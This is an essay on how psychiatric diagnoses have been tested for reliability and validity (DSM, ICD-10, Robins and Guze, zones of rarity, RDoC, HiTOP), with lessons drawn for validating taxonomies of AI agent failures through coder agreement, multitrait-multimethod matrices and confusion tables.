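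The average combines cases that nearly everyone recognised with cases that split the doctors. For a typical case of bipolar disorder, 94% chose that diagnosis, compared with 92% for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and 88% for depression. Only 37%, 43% and 54% chose schizophrenia for the three cases that the researchers had written or selected as examples of it. For a fourth case, of the related schizotypal disorder, 38% chose that diagnosis, 21% chose autism, 13% chose schizophrenia, and smaller shares chose depression and OCD. These percentages imply that two randomly chosen doctors would agree about 88% of the time on the bipolar case but only about 22% of the time on the schizotypal one.

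Doctors often made the same mistakes. In one schizophrenia case, 41% chose OCD, slightly more than chose schizophrenia. In another, 45% chose a personality disorder, and in the third, 25% chose bipolar disorder. Boberg and colleagues think doctors often fixed on a prominent symptom, such as an obsession, and gave too little weight to psychotic symptoms. ICD-10's diagnostic hierarchy gives schizophrenia precedence over OCD, but many doctors didn't apply it. Collecting more opinions wouldn't correct this kind of error, because in two of the three schizophrenia cases the most popular answer differed from the researchers'.

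In the 1962 study, pairs of psychiatrists agreed on 54% of patients, and in the new survey, pairs of doctors agreed on about 55% of cases. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because the earlier psychiatrists examined real patients and used different categories.

Boberg and colleagues suggest that agreement is likely to be lower in ordinary clinics than in their survey. That is plausible for any one of their cases, since real patients don't arrive with the relevant facts already selected. It's less clear for the overall alpha, because four of the nine cases came from the schizophrenia spectrum, which the researchers expected to be difficult. The same doctors would probably have had a higher alpha if more of the cases had been typical depression and bipolar disorder.

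The researchers also didn't tell the doctors to work through the ICD-10 criteria, so the survey measures how doctors diagnose when they aren't required to follow the criteria. It can't establish whether the criteria are unclear. The researchers could find out by repeating the survey and telling a random half of the doctors to check every criterion. If agreement rose sharply in that half, the main problem would be that doctors don't use the criteria. If it stayed near 0.48, the criteria would probably need work.

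## Why did agreement on diagnoses not make them valid?

Agreement shows that clinicians apply a rule in the same way, but not that the rule picks out people with the same illness. DSM-III, for example, required six months of continuous illness for a diagnosis of schizophrenia. Hyman (2010), in *The Diagnosis of Mental Disorders*, writes that the choice of six months had no empirical basis. The fixed period made agreement easier because it was more precise than asking whether the illness was "chronic".

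According to Hyman, this rule removed the difference between American and British rates of schizophrenia. American psychiatrists had also been diagnosing it in short illnesses, which DSM-III no longer allowed. Some of their patients were diagnosed with bipolar disorder instead, which may well have helped them, because lithium works for bipolar disorder but not for schizophrenia. But ICD-10 requires only one month of symptoms, so someone who has been ill for three months can have schizophrenia under one manual and not under the other, even if everyone using the same manual agrees.

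Hyman cites a study that compared ICD-10 with DSM-IV on disorders for which both manuals were meant to identify the same patients. Their criteria agreed 83% of the time for a depressive episode, 64% for OCD and only 35% for PTSD.

### The five tests of Robins and Guze

Two members of the St. Louis group, Robins and Guze, had already proposed a way to check whether a diagnosis is valid. *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness* (1970) describes five kinds of work. Clinical description covers the typical symptoms, who gets them and what sets them off. Laboratory studies look for a physical or psychological finding that goes with the diagnosis. Delimitation from other disorders means writing criteria to exclude patients with a different illness. Follow-up studies check whether patients keep the same diagnosis over the years and have similar outcomes. Family studies check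 whether the disorder is unusually common among close relatives.

Robins and Guze tried this on schizophrenia. They used follow-up and family studies to separate patients with a poor prognosis from those with a good one, and concluded that good-prognosis "schizophrenia" was a different illness rather than a mild form of schizophrenia.

Most of this evidence comes from outside the definition of the disorder, so it can test validity in a way that kappa can't. For example, whether a patient's sister is ill doesn't depend on whether two clinicians agree on the patient's diagnosis. DSM-III greatly increased the number of diagnoses, but its developers never applied the method systematically, as *The DSM validation method and its decision points* (Rodríguez Puente, 2026) explains.

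One kind of follow-up supported the diagnosis of schizophrenia. Guze, Cloninger and colleagues (1983), in *A Follow-up and Family Study of Schizophrenia*, reassessed 500 clinic patients without using their original diagnoses. Patients who had met the criteria for schizophrenia were diagnosed very consistently over many years.

Agreement on a diagnosis of schizophrenia didn't make patients' outcomes easy to predict. *Psychiatric classifications* (Jablensky, 2016) describes a World Health Organization study that identified a core group of patients who met three different definitions of schizophrenia at once. The course and outcome of their illness didn't differ significantly from those of the other patients, although meeting all three definitions should have made the group more uniform. In later long-term studies, over half the patients counted as recovered. Even a successful prediction of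 chronic illness would be partly circular, because a definition that requires six months of illness already excludes everyone who recovered sooner.

Some other categories did worse. *The DSM*, a critical review from 2014, cites a meta-analysis of 546 studies of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The meta-analysis found that the DSM-IV subtypes were neither discrete nor stable enough to count as separate forms of the disorder.

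In family studies, the brother or sister of someone with schizophrenia has about a 9% risk of developing it, compared with 1% in the general population, so the diagnosis seems to track something heritable. But the same families also include people with bipolar disorder and with conditions in between. In one Scottish family, relatives with schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder or recurrent depression had the same rearranged piece of chromosome 1. Owen and Doherty (2016), in *What can we learn from the high rates of schizophrenia*, discuss a deletion on chromosome 22 that raises the lifetime risk of schizophrenia to about 25%. ADHD, autism and anxiety disorders are also common in people with the deletion. These findings are good evidence that the disorders are not arbitrary inventions, and fairly good evidence that the manual's boundaries between them are in the wrong places.

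Laboratory studies contributed the least. Banzato (2008) surveyed the whole field in *Critical evaluation of current diagnostic systems* and concluded that most diagnoses were supported neither by a specific cause nor by several independent kinds of evidence that agreed.

The different kinds of evidence can also conflict. Rodríguez Puente describes two rival ways of dividing schizophrenia into subtypes. One was more reliable and did better in follow-up assessments, while the other gave more stable diagnoses and its subtypes ran more strongly in families. More data of the same kinds wouldn't settle which evidence matters more. The psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler, who expanded Robins and Guze's list in 1980, later acknowledged that such choices require value judgments. The current DSM guidelines list eleven kinds of evidence and give six high priority, without explaining the choice.

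### Zones of rarity

Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, thought Robins and Guze had overlooked the possibility that disorders shade into one another. Their method could identify which discrete disorder a patient had, but it assumed that discrete disorders existed. Running in families, for example, is equally compatible with a discrete disorder and with a trait that varies continuously, as height does. Robins and Guze had also noticed that their criteria didn't predict outcomes perfectly and concluded that the criteria needed refining, but refinement would not have helped if good and poor prognosis shade into each other.

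Kendell and Jablensky therefore asked whether there is a gap between a disorder and its neighbours. If we lined up patients from the most typical case of schizophrenia to the most typical case of bipolar disorder and found few in the middle, that sparse region would be a "zone of rarity" and the boundary between the disorders would be natural. If the middle were as crowded as the ends, any line between the disorders would be arbitrary.

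They proposed that a diagnosis is valid only if it meets one of two conditions. A diagnosis defined by its symptoms must have a zone of rarity separating it from neighbouring disorders and from normality. A diagnosis defined by something more fundamental, such as an abnormal gene or a change in tissue, must be clearly different at that level from conditions that look similar. Down's syndrome meets the second condition because its defining feature is an extra chromosome 21. Some people have the extra chromosome in only some of their cells, but they are too rare to make the distinction unclear.

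The second condition doesn't require anyone to know the full cause. Pathologists could recognise Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease by its spongy brain tissue long before anyone had thought of prions, the abnormal proteins that cause it.

On this account, a diagnosis is either valid or not, regardless of who uses it, but its utility comes in degrees and depends on the purpose. A diagnosis is useful if it provides nontrivial information about prognosis or treatment, or suggests testable ideas about causes. A diagnosis of schizophrenia may be invaluable to a psychiatrist but of little use to a geneticist. One disorder can also have several useful definitions. The narrow DSM-IV definition of schizophrenia is better for predicting outcome, and a broad "schizophrenia spectrum" is better for studying heredity.

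Most psychiatric diagnoses, including schizophrenia, had not met either condition. Most attempts to find zones of rarity had failed, but there had been few suitable studies, so Kendell and Jablensky didn't claim that anyone had shown there were no boundaries.

### Is the test too strict?

High blood pressure is an awkward case for this definition. Kendell and Jablensky themselves point out that blood pressure varies continuously, with no gap between healthy and unhealthy readings. Doctors set thresholds based on how the risk of heart disease rises with pressure, and have moved them as evidence came in. It would be odd to call the diagnosis invalid when the condition has known consequences and effective treatments. A scale just seems to describe blood pressure more accurately than a yes/no category does. If so, checking for a zone of rarity would help researchers choose between a category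 and a scale, but wouldn't show whether they were measuring anything real.

Wakefield (2016), in *Against utility*, makes a more basic objection. He thinks two disorders are distinct if different things have gone wrong, even when there is no gap between their symptoms. A fault in one mental system can disturb others connected to it, so patients with different faults may have similar symptoms.

Suppose two equally common disorders have unrelated causes, and each produces a bell-shaped spread of scores, equally wide, on the same symptom scale. The combined scores will dip in the middle only if the two averages are more than two standard deviations apart. If they are 1.5 standard deviations apart, researchers will see a single hump and may conclude that there is only one disorder.

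Researchers can partly overcome this by analyzing many symptoms together, since groups that overlap on each symptom may separate on the combination. Kendell and Jablensky cite one such analysis that distinguished schizophrenia from other disorders. Still, finding a gap supports a boundary much more strongly than failing to find one counts against it. Kendell had made much the same point in 1980.

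Wakefield also rejects the sharp division between validity and utility. Psychiatrists have always used course, outcome and response to treatment as evidence that a diagnosis is valid, so he thinks a diagnosis that predicts them is partly valid. He worries that once utility becomes a separate goal, people will defend a category because it is familiar or because insurers pay for it. Ghaemi (2016), in *Utility without validity is useless*, agrees that scientific evidence should come first, and would accept a purely practical diagnosis only when the clinical need is compelling and there is no such evidence.

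Allen Frances, who led the work on DSM-IV, agreed with Jablensky in the same exchange. He gave the example of "psychosis", which is used loosely for anything from a drug reaction to schizophrenia. These conditions have different prognoses and need different treatments, so a psychiatrist who refuses to distinguish them until their causes are known will treat some patients badly.

The dispute is partly about words, because both sides would collect much the same evidence. Wakefield seems right that validity can be partial. A diagnosis that predicts relapse but not response to treatment has some support, and calling it simply "not valid" hides that. But Kendell and Jablensky's question, "useful to whom, and for what?", is still worth asking, because once people have good reason to trust a category for one purpose, they tend to use it for others. The question is close to Messick's view that validity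 belongs to the use of a score, though their all-or-nothing standard for validity is closer to Borsboom's.

### Several diagnoses in one patient

If disorders were separate illnesses, we would expect most people who have one to have only one. The National Comorbidity Survey Replication interviewed 9,282 American adults at home. In 2005, Ronald Kessler and colleagues reported that 45% of those with a disorder in the past year had at least two, and 23% had three or more. The sample came from the general population, so the overlap can't be explained by people with several disorders being more likely to seek treatment.

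Two diagnoses may occur together for several reasons. One disorder may raise the risk of another, as mania does for substance abuse. The two disorders may share a cause. Kendell and Jablensky cite evidence that the genetic basis of generalised anxiety is very similar to that of major depression, and perhaps the same. Or the manual may have split one disorder in two, a possibility Frances and colleagues raised in 1990, according to *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder* (2022).

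Comorbidity might also arise because symptoms cause each other directly. Young (2015), in *Causality in Psychiatry*, contrasts "network" models, which describe this, with the traditional assumption that an underlying disorder causes all the symptoms. If worry keeps someone awake and lack of sleep lowers their mood, they may meet the criteria for both anxiety and depression without having two separate illnesses. High comorbidity is compatible with all of these explanations, so it raises doubts about the categories but can't show what should replace them.

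It also makes research on the categories harder to apply. Hyman points out that most clinical trials recruit patients with a single "pure" disorder, who may be an unusual minority of those needing treatment. In larger trials with more typical patients, depression treatments worked less well for the many who also had symptoms such as anxiety.

### Many patients under one diagnosis

A diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, and two people with five each may share only one. One of the symptoms must be low mood or loss of interest, which leaves 227 combinations that qualify. Borderline personality disorder once required at least five of eight criteria, which allowed 93 combinations.

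PTSD has far more. In DSM-5, a patient needs at least one of five symptoms of re-experiencing the event, one of two kinds of avoidance, two of seven changes in mood and thinking, and two of six changes in arousal. There are 31, 3, 120 and 57 ways to meet these requirements, so the total is

31 × 3 × 120 × 57 = 636,120

Galatzer-Levy and Bryant put this number in the title of their 2013 paper, *636,120 Ways to Have Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*. It is weaker evidence against the diagnosis than it sounds, because any long checklist, even one for flu, allows a huge number of symptom combinations, and most of them may never occur.

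Fried and Nesse (2015), in *Depression is not a consistent syndrome*, provide better evidence because they counted symptom combinations in real patients. They found 1,030 different symptom profiles among 3,703 outpatients with depression. The most common profile accounted for only 1.8% of the patients, and 501 profiles belonged to one person each. They could find more than 227 profiles because they described symptoms more finely than the nine criteria do. Accounting for the severity of depression didn't reduce the variety.

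Adding up symptoms and treating equal totals as equivalent hides differences between patients. A patient who can't sleep or eat may get the same score as one who feels worthless and suicidal, and a trial that reports only average scores won't show whether a drug helped one and not the other. Different symptoms don't prove that patients have different illnesses, though, since a single infection can affect people very differently.

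Different diagnoses also often share treatments. Doctors prescribe the same class of antidepressants for depression, panic disorder, social anxiety and OCD. In 2017, David Barlow and colleagues published a trial with 223 patients that compared one psychological treatment for emotional disorders in general with treatments tailored to each of four anxiety-related diagnoses. The general treatment worked about as well, so knowing the exact diagnosis added little to the choice of therapy for these patients. Painkillers help with both broken bones and headaches, so a shared treatment doesn't show that the four disorders are the same. Some diagnostic distinctions do matter for treatment, as lithium shows.

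### When the manual decides what research can find

Hyman directed the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) from 1996 to 2001, and found that the DSM had become what he calls an "epistemic prison". Most researchers understood that its categories were provisional, but grant committees almost always required DSM criteria, and so did most journals. This is reification, which means treating a label invented for convenience as a real thing.

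It is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one. If a genetic study records only whether each person meets the criteria for schizophrenia, nobody can use its data to find out whether some other grouping of symptoms would match the genes better. Hyman was baffled to learn that many of the genetic studies his institute had funded were designed this way. When their results were negative, it was hard to tell whether the genetic methods were too weak or the diagnoses were the wrong thing to look for. (He thinks the methods were inadequate in any case.)

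The manual also affected drug development. Much of the lasting disability in schizophrenia comes from problems with memory and thinking, which existing drugs barely improved. DSM-IV didn't include these problems in its criteria, so the US drug regulator held that it couldn't accept them on its own as something a new drug might treat. It accepted them only after a special series of meetings with NIMH, academics and drug companies.

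Studies that start from the manual's categories can still produce evidence against them, as the family studies did. But researchers can't easily use such studies to find alternatives, and each new study also makes the existing categories look more established. *What kind of science for psychiatry?* (2014) describes how accumulating evidence can make a category seem natural or even inevitable. DSM-IV warned readers not to assume that its disorders had absolute boundaries, but Hyman doubts that the warning had much effect, if people read it at all.

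### RDoC and HiTOP

NIMH responded with the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), which it began developing around 2009. Researchers start with a basic function, such as responding to threats, learning from rewards or holding something in memory. They study it at several levels, from genes and brain circuits to behaviour and what people say about themselves. They can also recruit patients with different diagnoses, or none, and see whether the results differ by diagnosis. In 2013, Hyman's successor, Thomas Insel, announced that NIMH would move its research away from DSM categories. "The weakness is its lack of validity," he wrote of the manual, as quoted in *Is justice served by reliance on ICD and DSM classifications* (2026).

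One of the best-known results of this kind came from Brett Clementz and colleagues in 2016. They tested 711 people with schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder or bipolar disorder with psychosis, using measures such as eye movements and electrical activity in the brain. The patients fell into three groups, or "biotypes", that cut across the three diagnoses. A study of schizophrenia alone could not have found this. But RDoC was always a research framework, and it hasn't given clinicians new diagnoses. Young reports that critics find it too focused on the brain and too reductionistic. Frances expects slow progress under any framework and thinks brain research is often irrelevant to clinical practice.

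Roman Kotov and a large group of colleagues proposed the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology, or HiTOP, in 2017. They used statistics to find which symptoms tend to occur together and arranged them in levels, with narrow symptoms at the bottom and broad dimensions at the top. Depression and generalised anxiety both belong to a broad "internalizing" dimension, so a high score on what they have in common accounts for a patient having both. HiTOP also replaces yes/no diagnoses with scores, which avoids imposing a cutoff where symptoms vary continuously.

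There is good evidence for using scores. In 2011, Markon, Chmielewski and Miller combined 58 studies and found that continuous measures of mental disorders were about 15% more reliable than yes/no measures and 37% more valid, judged by how strongly they correlated with other measures. The dimensional approach also had one large practical success when ICD-11, in effect since 2022, replaced most of its separate personality disorders with a single diagnosis graded by severity, to which clinicians can add a description of the patient's traits. Kendell and Jablensky had suggested in 2003 that such a change might be coming. It was not a result of HiTOP, but it drew on the same kind of research.

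The main objection to HiTOP is that symptoms that occur together may not have the same cause. Gerald Haeffel and colleagues argued in 2022 that grouping by surface resemblance would put whales with sharks. Hyman had made a similar point about the DSM, using the wings of insects, birds and bats as his example, so HiTOP may have improved the statistics but kept the DSM's basic weakness. HiTOP's dimensions also depend on which symptoms researchers ask about. Clinicians still have to decide whether to treat someone, so they need thresholds on the scores, as they do for blood pressure.

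Neither system has replaced the DSM, which Rodríguez Puente described in April 2026 as the world's most widely used and influential psychiatric classification.

### What carries over to AI failures

The six-month rule for schizophrenia has the same weakness as the 50-step rule for "loss of focus", so failure taxonomies also need evidence from outside their definitions. Like diagnoses, failure labels can be reified. If a team publishes only a table of labels, later researchers can count the labels but can't regroup the failures. They can if the team publishes the full traces, which is much easier than publishing complete records of psychiatric patients' lives.

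AI researchers can also repeat runs, so they don't have to wait years to learn whether a failure recurs. They can assign remedies at random without worrying about consent or placebo effects, for instance by giving half of the systems labelled "incorrect verification" a checker that runs the code. And they can cause a failure on purpose, which psychiatrists could not ethically do with depression. If they break the checker and coders don't apply the label more often, something is wrong with the label.

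Zones of rarity are harder to interpret for AI failures because researchers choose the tasks. If a benchmark contains only very short and very long tasks, its failures may form two clusters with a gap between them, and the gap will disappear once someone adds tasks of medium length. Psychiatrists can check for this kind of mistake by surveying the general population. AI researchers have no equivalent population of agent runs to survey, only the tasks that people happen to have tried or recorded.

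The larger difference is that AI systems change quickly. Hyman cites a book from 1621 as evidence that the symptoms of major mental disorders have stayed much the same for centuries, whereas an AI failure mode may last only until the next model. Developers may train a new model to avoid the failures that a taxonomy has named, and the failures that remain may look similar but have different causes. A psychiatrist can reasonably apply a twenty-year-old follow-up study to a patient today, but a team that validated its categories on last year's model has to test at least some of them again on this year's.

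## Are the categories distinct, or one failure under several names?

Two categories in a failure taxonomy may be one failure under two names, just as two psychiatric diagnoses that often occur together may be one disorder. If coders who mark a run for "task derailment" nearly always mark it for "step repetition" too, the labels may describe two failures that tend to occur together, or one failure counted twice.

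### Two traits, two methods

The classic way to check whether categories are distinct comes from psychological testing. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) points out that a test can fail by correlating too strongly with something it was meant to differ from. In one of its examples, three parts of a "social intelligence" test had an average correlation of about 0.28 with one another, but about 0.33 with parts of a general mental alertness test that used a different kind of task. These results gave no reason to think social intelligence was a separate ability.

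Every score depends on both the trait and the method used to measure it. For example, raters let their general impression of a person influence ratings that ought to be separate, which psychologists call a halo effect. In one early study, ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63. With only one trait or one method, nobody can tell how much of a correlation comes from the method. Campbell and Fiske therefore asked researchers to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

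When two methods measure the same trait, their results should agree substantially. They should agree more than the results of two methods measuring different traits and, ideally, more than the results of a single method measuring different traits. The traits should also be related to each other in much the same way whichever method the researcher uses.

In most of the published data that Campbell and Fiske examined, different traits measured by the same method often correlated more strongly than the same trait measured by different methods. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings may mostly have recorded how much classmates liked a child.

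For failure labels, the traits are the categories and the methods are the kinds of coder. Suppose human experts and an AI judge separately check the same runs for "step repetition" and "task derailment", answering yes or no for each. The table gives two invented sets of correlations among their answers.

| Labels compared | Distinct categories | Halo |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition: human and AI judge | 0.60 | 0.35 |
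| Derailment: human and AI judge | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Repetition and derailment: both from the human | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Repetition and derailment: both from the AI judge | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Repetition from the human, derailment from the AI judge | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Derailment from the human, repetition from the AI judge | 0.20 | 0.28 |

In the "distinct" column, the human's and the judge's labels for the same category agree much more than either coder's labels for the two categories do. In the "halo" column, a coder who marks a run for one failure usually marks it for the other, and the human's "step repetition" label predicts the judge's "task derailment" label almost as well as it predicts the judge's "step repetition" label. A team that used only the AI judge would have seen the 0.70 and might have concluded that derailed agents tend to repeat themselves.

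AI judges show halo effects. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 AI judges score 2,377 student essays. When a judge gave all its sub-scores in one call, its general impression of the essay influenced them all. Scoring each dimension in a separate call roughly halved this effect. A check using the same scoring scheme found no credible evidence that the effect was larger than in trained humans, so the judges may be no worse. Teams that label failures can do the same by having coders check one category at a time.

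The methods also need to be fairly independent. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones, with a continuum between the two. Agreement between two people reading the same trace with the same codebook is near the reliability end, and it stays close to that end if an AI judge replaces one of them. A script that looks for identical tool calls would be a much more independent check on "step repetition".

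Very different methods may be unable to detect the same failures. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* describes an agent that had to find two figures in a video and made them up. Human annotators found four failures in the run. An evaluation of the whole run caught poor retrieval, wasted resources and the invented answer, while an evaluation of individual steps caught a formatting error and the invented answer. The two methods agreed on only one of the four failures, but that is little evidence that the other three are bad categories.

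Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, point out that the original approach uses raw correlations, which contain measurement error, and has no formal statistical tests. They add that the boundary between trait and method can be unclear. Their extended version measures each trait in several ways to correct for error, then formally tests whether the correlations differ. They also allow that differences between methods may be informative. For example, if experts who read whole runs find more derailment than experts who read single steps, derailment may be hard to see in one step.

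### Low correlations prove little

Without the second method, a weak correlation between labels doesn't show that the categories are distinct, because random labels are uncorrelated too. If a coder flips one coin for "step repetition" and another for "task derailment", the two labels will have a correlation of about zero. The problem appears only when a second coder labels the same runs and the two coders agree on each category no more often than chance. MAST's developers skip the second method and argue from weak correlations that their categories are distinct.

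Two labels for the same failure can correlate weakly if coders apply them inconsistently. By the attenuation formula, two such labels would have a correlation of only 0.40 if each had a reliability of 0.40 and their errors were independent.

Differences in frequency also limit the correlation. Suppose 40% of runs contain a tool error and 5% contain a timeout. Even if every timeout is a tool error, the correlation between the two labels is only 0.28.

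If coders must choose exactly one label per run, correlations between categories will be low whether or not the labels mean anything. With 14 equally common categories, for example, any two will have a correlation of about −0.08. Correlations are therefore mainly worth reporting when coders could have applied both labels to the same run, and when there is separate evidence that they can apply each label consistently.

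### Which categories do coders confuse?

For taxonomies that allow one label per run, a confusion table is more useful than a correlation. It counts how often one coder chose each category when the other coder chose each category. Here is an invented one for 100 failed runs:

| | Coder B: wrong plan | Coder B: departed from plan | Coder B: tool error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: wrong plan | 13 | 11 | 1 |
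| Coder A: departed from plan | 10 | 14 | 1 |
| Coder A: tool error | 2 | 0 | 48 |

The coders agree on 75 runs, and kappa is a respectable 0.60. But almost all the disagreements are between the two planning categories. Both coders chose a planning category in 48 runs, and they chose the same one in only 27. Kappa for those 48 runs is about 0.13.

*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) gives confusion tables for four AI models that labelled 7,067 sentences of mathematical reasoning. The categories were kinds of reasoning step, not failures. Compared with human labels, all four models had the most trouble telling neighbouring categories apart. They often labelled "analyze" or "verify" sentences as "implement", but recognised "read" and "answer" sentences easily. The stronger models made the same kinds of mistakes less often.

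These shared mistakes may come from unclear definitions or from similar tendencies in the models. Comparing two humans' labels for the same sentences would help distinguish these explanations, because unclear definitions should confuse the humans too.

Campbell and Fiske warned that nobody can show that a trait differs from all other traits, only from the ones included in the study. It's easy to show that "step repetition" differs from "authentication error". A team should put most of its effort into comparing step repetition with its closest neighbours, such as "unaware of termination conditions", MAST's category for agents that don't realise when to stop.

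### Occurring together or impossible to tell apart

When a taxonomy allows several labels per run, a coder who can't decide between two categories can tick both. So when two categories often appear together, coders may be confusing them, one failure may cause the other, or both may have a common cause.

If one failure causes another, the first should usually appear earlier in the trace, and agents should sometimes recover before the second happens. Preventing the first should make the second rarer, while preventing the second should leave the first mostly unchanged. If coders are confusing the two, different coders will give different names to the same step.

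Definitions can also create overlap. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies "answer drift" as a failure of group decision-making if the majority answer keeps changing, and as a failure of recovery if later discussion led the agents to abandon a correct answer. A single change of mind could meet both descriptions. Counting it twice would make the two kinds of failure look related, even though only one thing happened.

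In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that different kinds of failure often occurred together. They gave two AI agents half of a puzzle each and asked them to solve it by exchanging messages. An AI judge then checked each conversation for four problems: the agents made claims that neither half supported, didn't ask each other specific questions, didn't combine what they knew, or accepted an answer without recomputing it. The judge found at least two of these problems in 67% of failed runs.

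The largest overlap was between not combining information and not recomputing the answer. Of the runs with either problem, 67% had both, compared with 37% for unsupported claims and missing questions. The first problem plausibly causes the second, because an agent can't easily recompute an answer from combined facts if nobody has combined them. In one maze, the agents agreed on a first move and stopped after four messages, so they had almost nothing to recompute.

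Disagreement between coders doesn't seem to be the main explanation for the overlap. Four human experts labelled 100 runs, and their kappa was 0.69 for combining information and 0.57 for recomputing. They agreed least about unsupported claims (0.40), a category that wasn't part of the most overlapping pair.

Sun and colleagues then looked for evidence outside the labels. They added four instructions to the agents' prompt, one aimed at each problem, and measured how much of the gap between a pair of agents and a single agent with the whole puzzle disappeared. They repeated this with each instruction left out in turn. These are the results for the spatial puzzles, such as mazes:

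| Instructions in the prompt | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| All four | 27% |
| All except "combine information" | 30% |
| All except "recompute the answer" | 2% |

If the two labels named one problem, we would expect leaving out either instruction to have a similar effect. Sun and colleagues conclude that failing to recompute is causally separable from failing to combine. They may be right, but an agent told to recompute the answer has to combine the information first, so the instruction to combine it may have been redundant. The margins of error were also 10 to 13 percentage points. It would help to know whether each instruction affected only the label it was aimed at.

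Overlap should also be compared with what chance would produce. Two failures that each occur in more than 80% of runs will overlap heavily even if they are unrelated.

### Stuck, or still trying?

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, had three people independently label 536 failed runs by teams of agents working on web tasks. They used four categories adapted from MAST, and a run could have several. A fourth person then reviewed the evidence and decided the final labels.

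| Category | Kappa between the three coders | Runs with the final label |
|---|---|---|
| Violated a constraint of the task | 0.696 | 439 |
| Repeated or stalled progress | 0.374 | 288 |
| Unresolved runtime condition | 0.718 | 289 |
| Plan, action and outcome inconsistent | 0.688 | 466 |

The three coders agreed much less on repeated or stalled progress than on the other categories. The reviewer also added 123 labels that none of the coders had chosen, and 86 of them were in this category. Those 86 account for about 30% of the runs that ended up in it.

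Kappa treats it as agreement when all three coders omitted the label, even if the reviewer later overruled them. The published figures imply that the coders applied the label to about 21% of the runs on average, but after the review it applied to 54%. Any claim about how often agents get stuck would depend heavily on whose judgment the team used.

Luan and colleagues say the coders were unsure about the boundary of the category for repeated or stalled behaviour, and give a rule for separating it from unresolved runtime conditions, such as a page that won't load. Behaviour counts as repeated or stalled only if the agent keeps doing much the same thing after the trace has shown that its plan can't succeed. A single justified retry doesn't count, nor does a retry with new information. An unresolved problem without repetition belongs in the runtime category.

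Swapping these two categories can't explain all the disagreement. The coders were split on repeated or stalled progress in 167 runs but on runtime conditions in only 111, so at least 56 splits must have another explanation. The 86 added labels also suggest that the coders often didn't regard the repetition as a failure. They had to judge when a plan had become hopeless and whether another attempt was reasonable, and people could easily disagree about that without confusing the category with another. It's unclear from the paper whether the coders had the full rule when they labelled the runs. If they did, it wasn't enough to prevent the disagreement. Otherwise, someone should test it on new runs.

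The distinction matters because Luan and colleagues attach a different repair to each category. They ask a stuck agent to do something that makes progress, and an agent with a runtime problem to resolve it before continuing. Their method finds a suspicious step, replays the run up to that point and gives the agent the instruction for the failure's category. One attempt repaired 20.15% of the failures. Rerunning the whole task up to three times repaired 6.90%, and intervening once at a random step without such guidance repaired 3.73%.

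The experiment is good evidence that locating and describing a failure helps, but not that the four categories are distinct, because it tested the choice of step and the instruction together. To test the categories, researchers could choose the same step each time and give half the stuck agents the instruction meant for runtime problems. If it worked as well as the instruction meant for stuck agents, there would be less reason to separate the two categories.

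### Do separate taxonomies confirm each other?

Another argument for a set of categories is that different researchers arrived at similar ones. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) collected more than sixty named failure categories from 27 papers and grouped them into six clusters covering tool use, planning, long tasks, coordination between agents, safety, and problems with measurement. They argue that several of the papers drew overlapping distinctions despite using unrelated annotation processes, and consider this better evidence of validity than consistency within one team.

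If two teams had never read each other's work, studied different agents and still drew the same boundary, that would be the kind of independent agreement Campbell and Fiske wanted. But the synthesis can't count as another independent confirmation. Its authors built the clusters by grouping those papers' categories, so we would expect the clusters to resemble the categories.

The source papers may not be very independent of each other. Researchers read earlier taxonomies, use the same popular benchmarks and test similar models. Luan and colleagues took their categories directly from MAST, so the resemblance between those two taxonomies is not new evidence.

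Some agreement between taxonomies also comes from the structure of the task. One taxonomy of tool errors has seven types and another has four, and both include choosing the wrong tool and supplying bad inputs. A tool call consists of a name and inputs, so almost anyone who sorted tool errors would make that distinction. It's probably a sensible one, but finding it in both taxonomies doesn't show that the errors have different causes.

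Taxonomies can also easily seem to agree more than they do. Albayaydh and colleagues say that MAST's three groups map closely onto their coordination and measurement clusters. MAST's verification group covers agents that fail to check their work. The measurement cluster covers whether benchmark scores can be trusted, which they may not be if, for example, a model saw the answers in training. Both involve checking something, but they are different problems, and elsewhere Albayaydh and colleagues put all three MAST groups under coordination.

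Even if two taxonomies use the same name, they may apply it to different cases, as the two main psychiatric manuals do with PTSD. A better test would be to have separate teams label the same traces with two taxonomies and see whether the supposedly matching categories contain the same runs. Researchers could also ask people who haven't seen the clusters to sort the sixty category definitions. Albayaydh and colleagues acknowledge that another team might draw the boundaries somewhat differently.

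### Merging and splitting

If coders confuse two categories, merging them will usually improve agreement. In the invented confusion table, merging "wrong plan" and "departed from plan" would raise kappa from 0.60 to 0.92, although the coders would understand the runs no better. A taxonomy with the single category "failure" would produce no disagreement at all. Fei and colleagues allowed merging when they revised their taxonomy between rounds, so some of their final agreement may have come from dropping difficult distinctions.

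Merging categories can also throw away information that developers need. Suppose half of the planning failures are wrong plans and half are departures from a correct plan. Each kind has its own remedy, which fixes 60% of that kind and none of the other. If the team merges the categories and applies only one remedy, it will fix 30% of the planning failures.

Suppose it keeps the two categories, even though its coders agree on only 27 of the 48 runs. If the coders are equally accurate, make independent mistakes and are right more often than wrong, each is right about 68% of the time. Choosing the remedy by one coder's label would then fix about 41%. These labels are too unreliable for publishing separate counts, but they would still lead to better repairs than the merged category.

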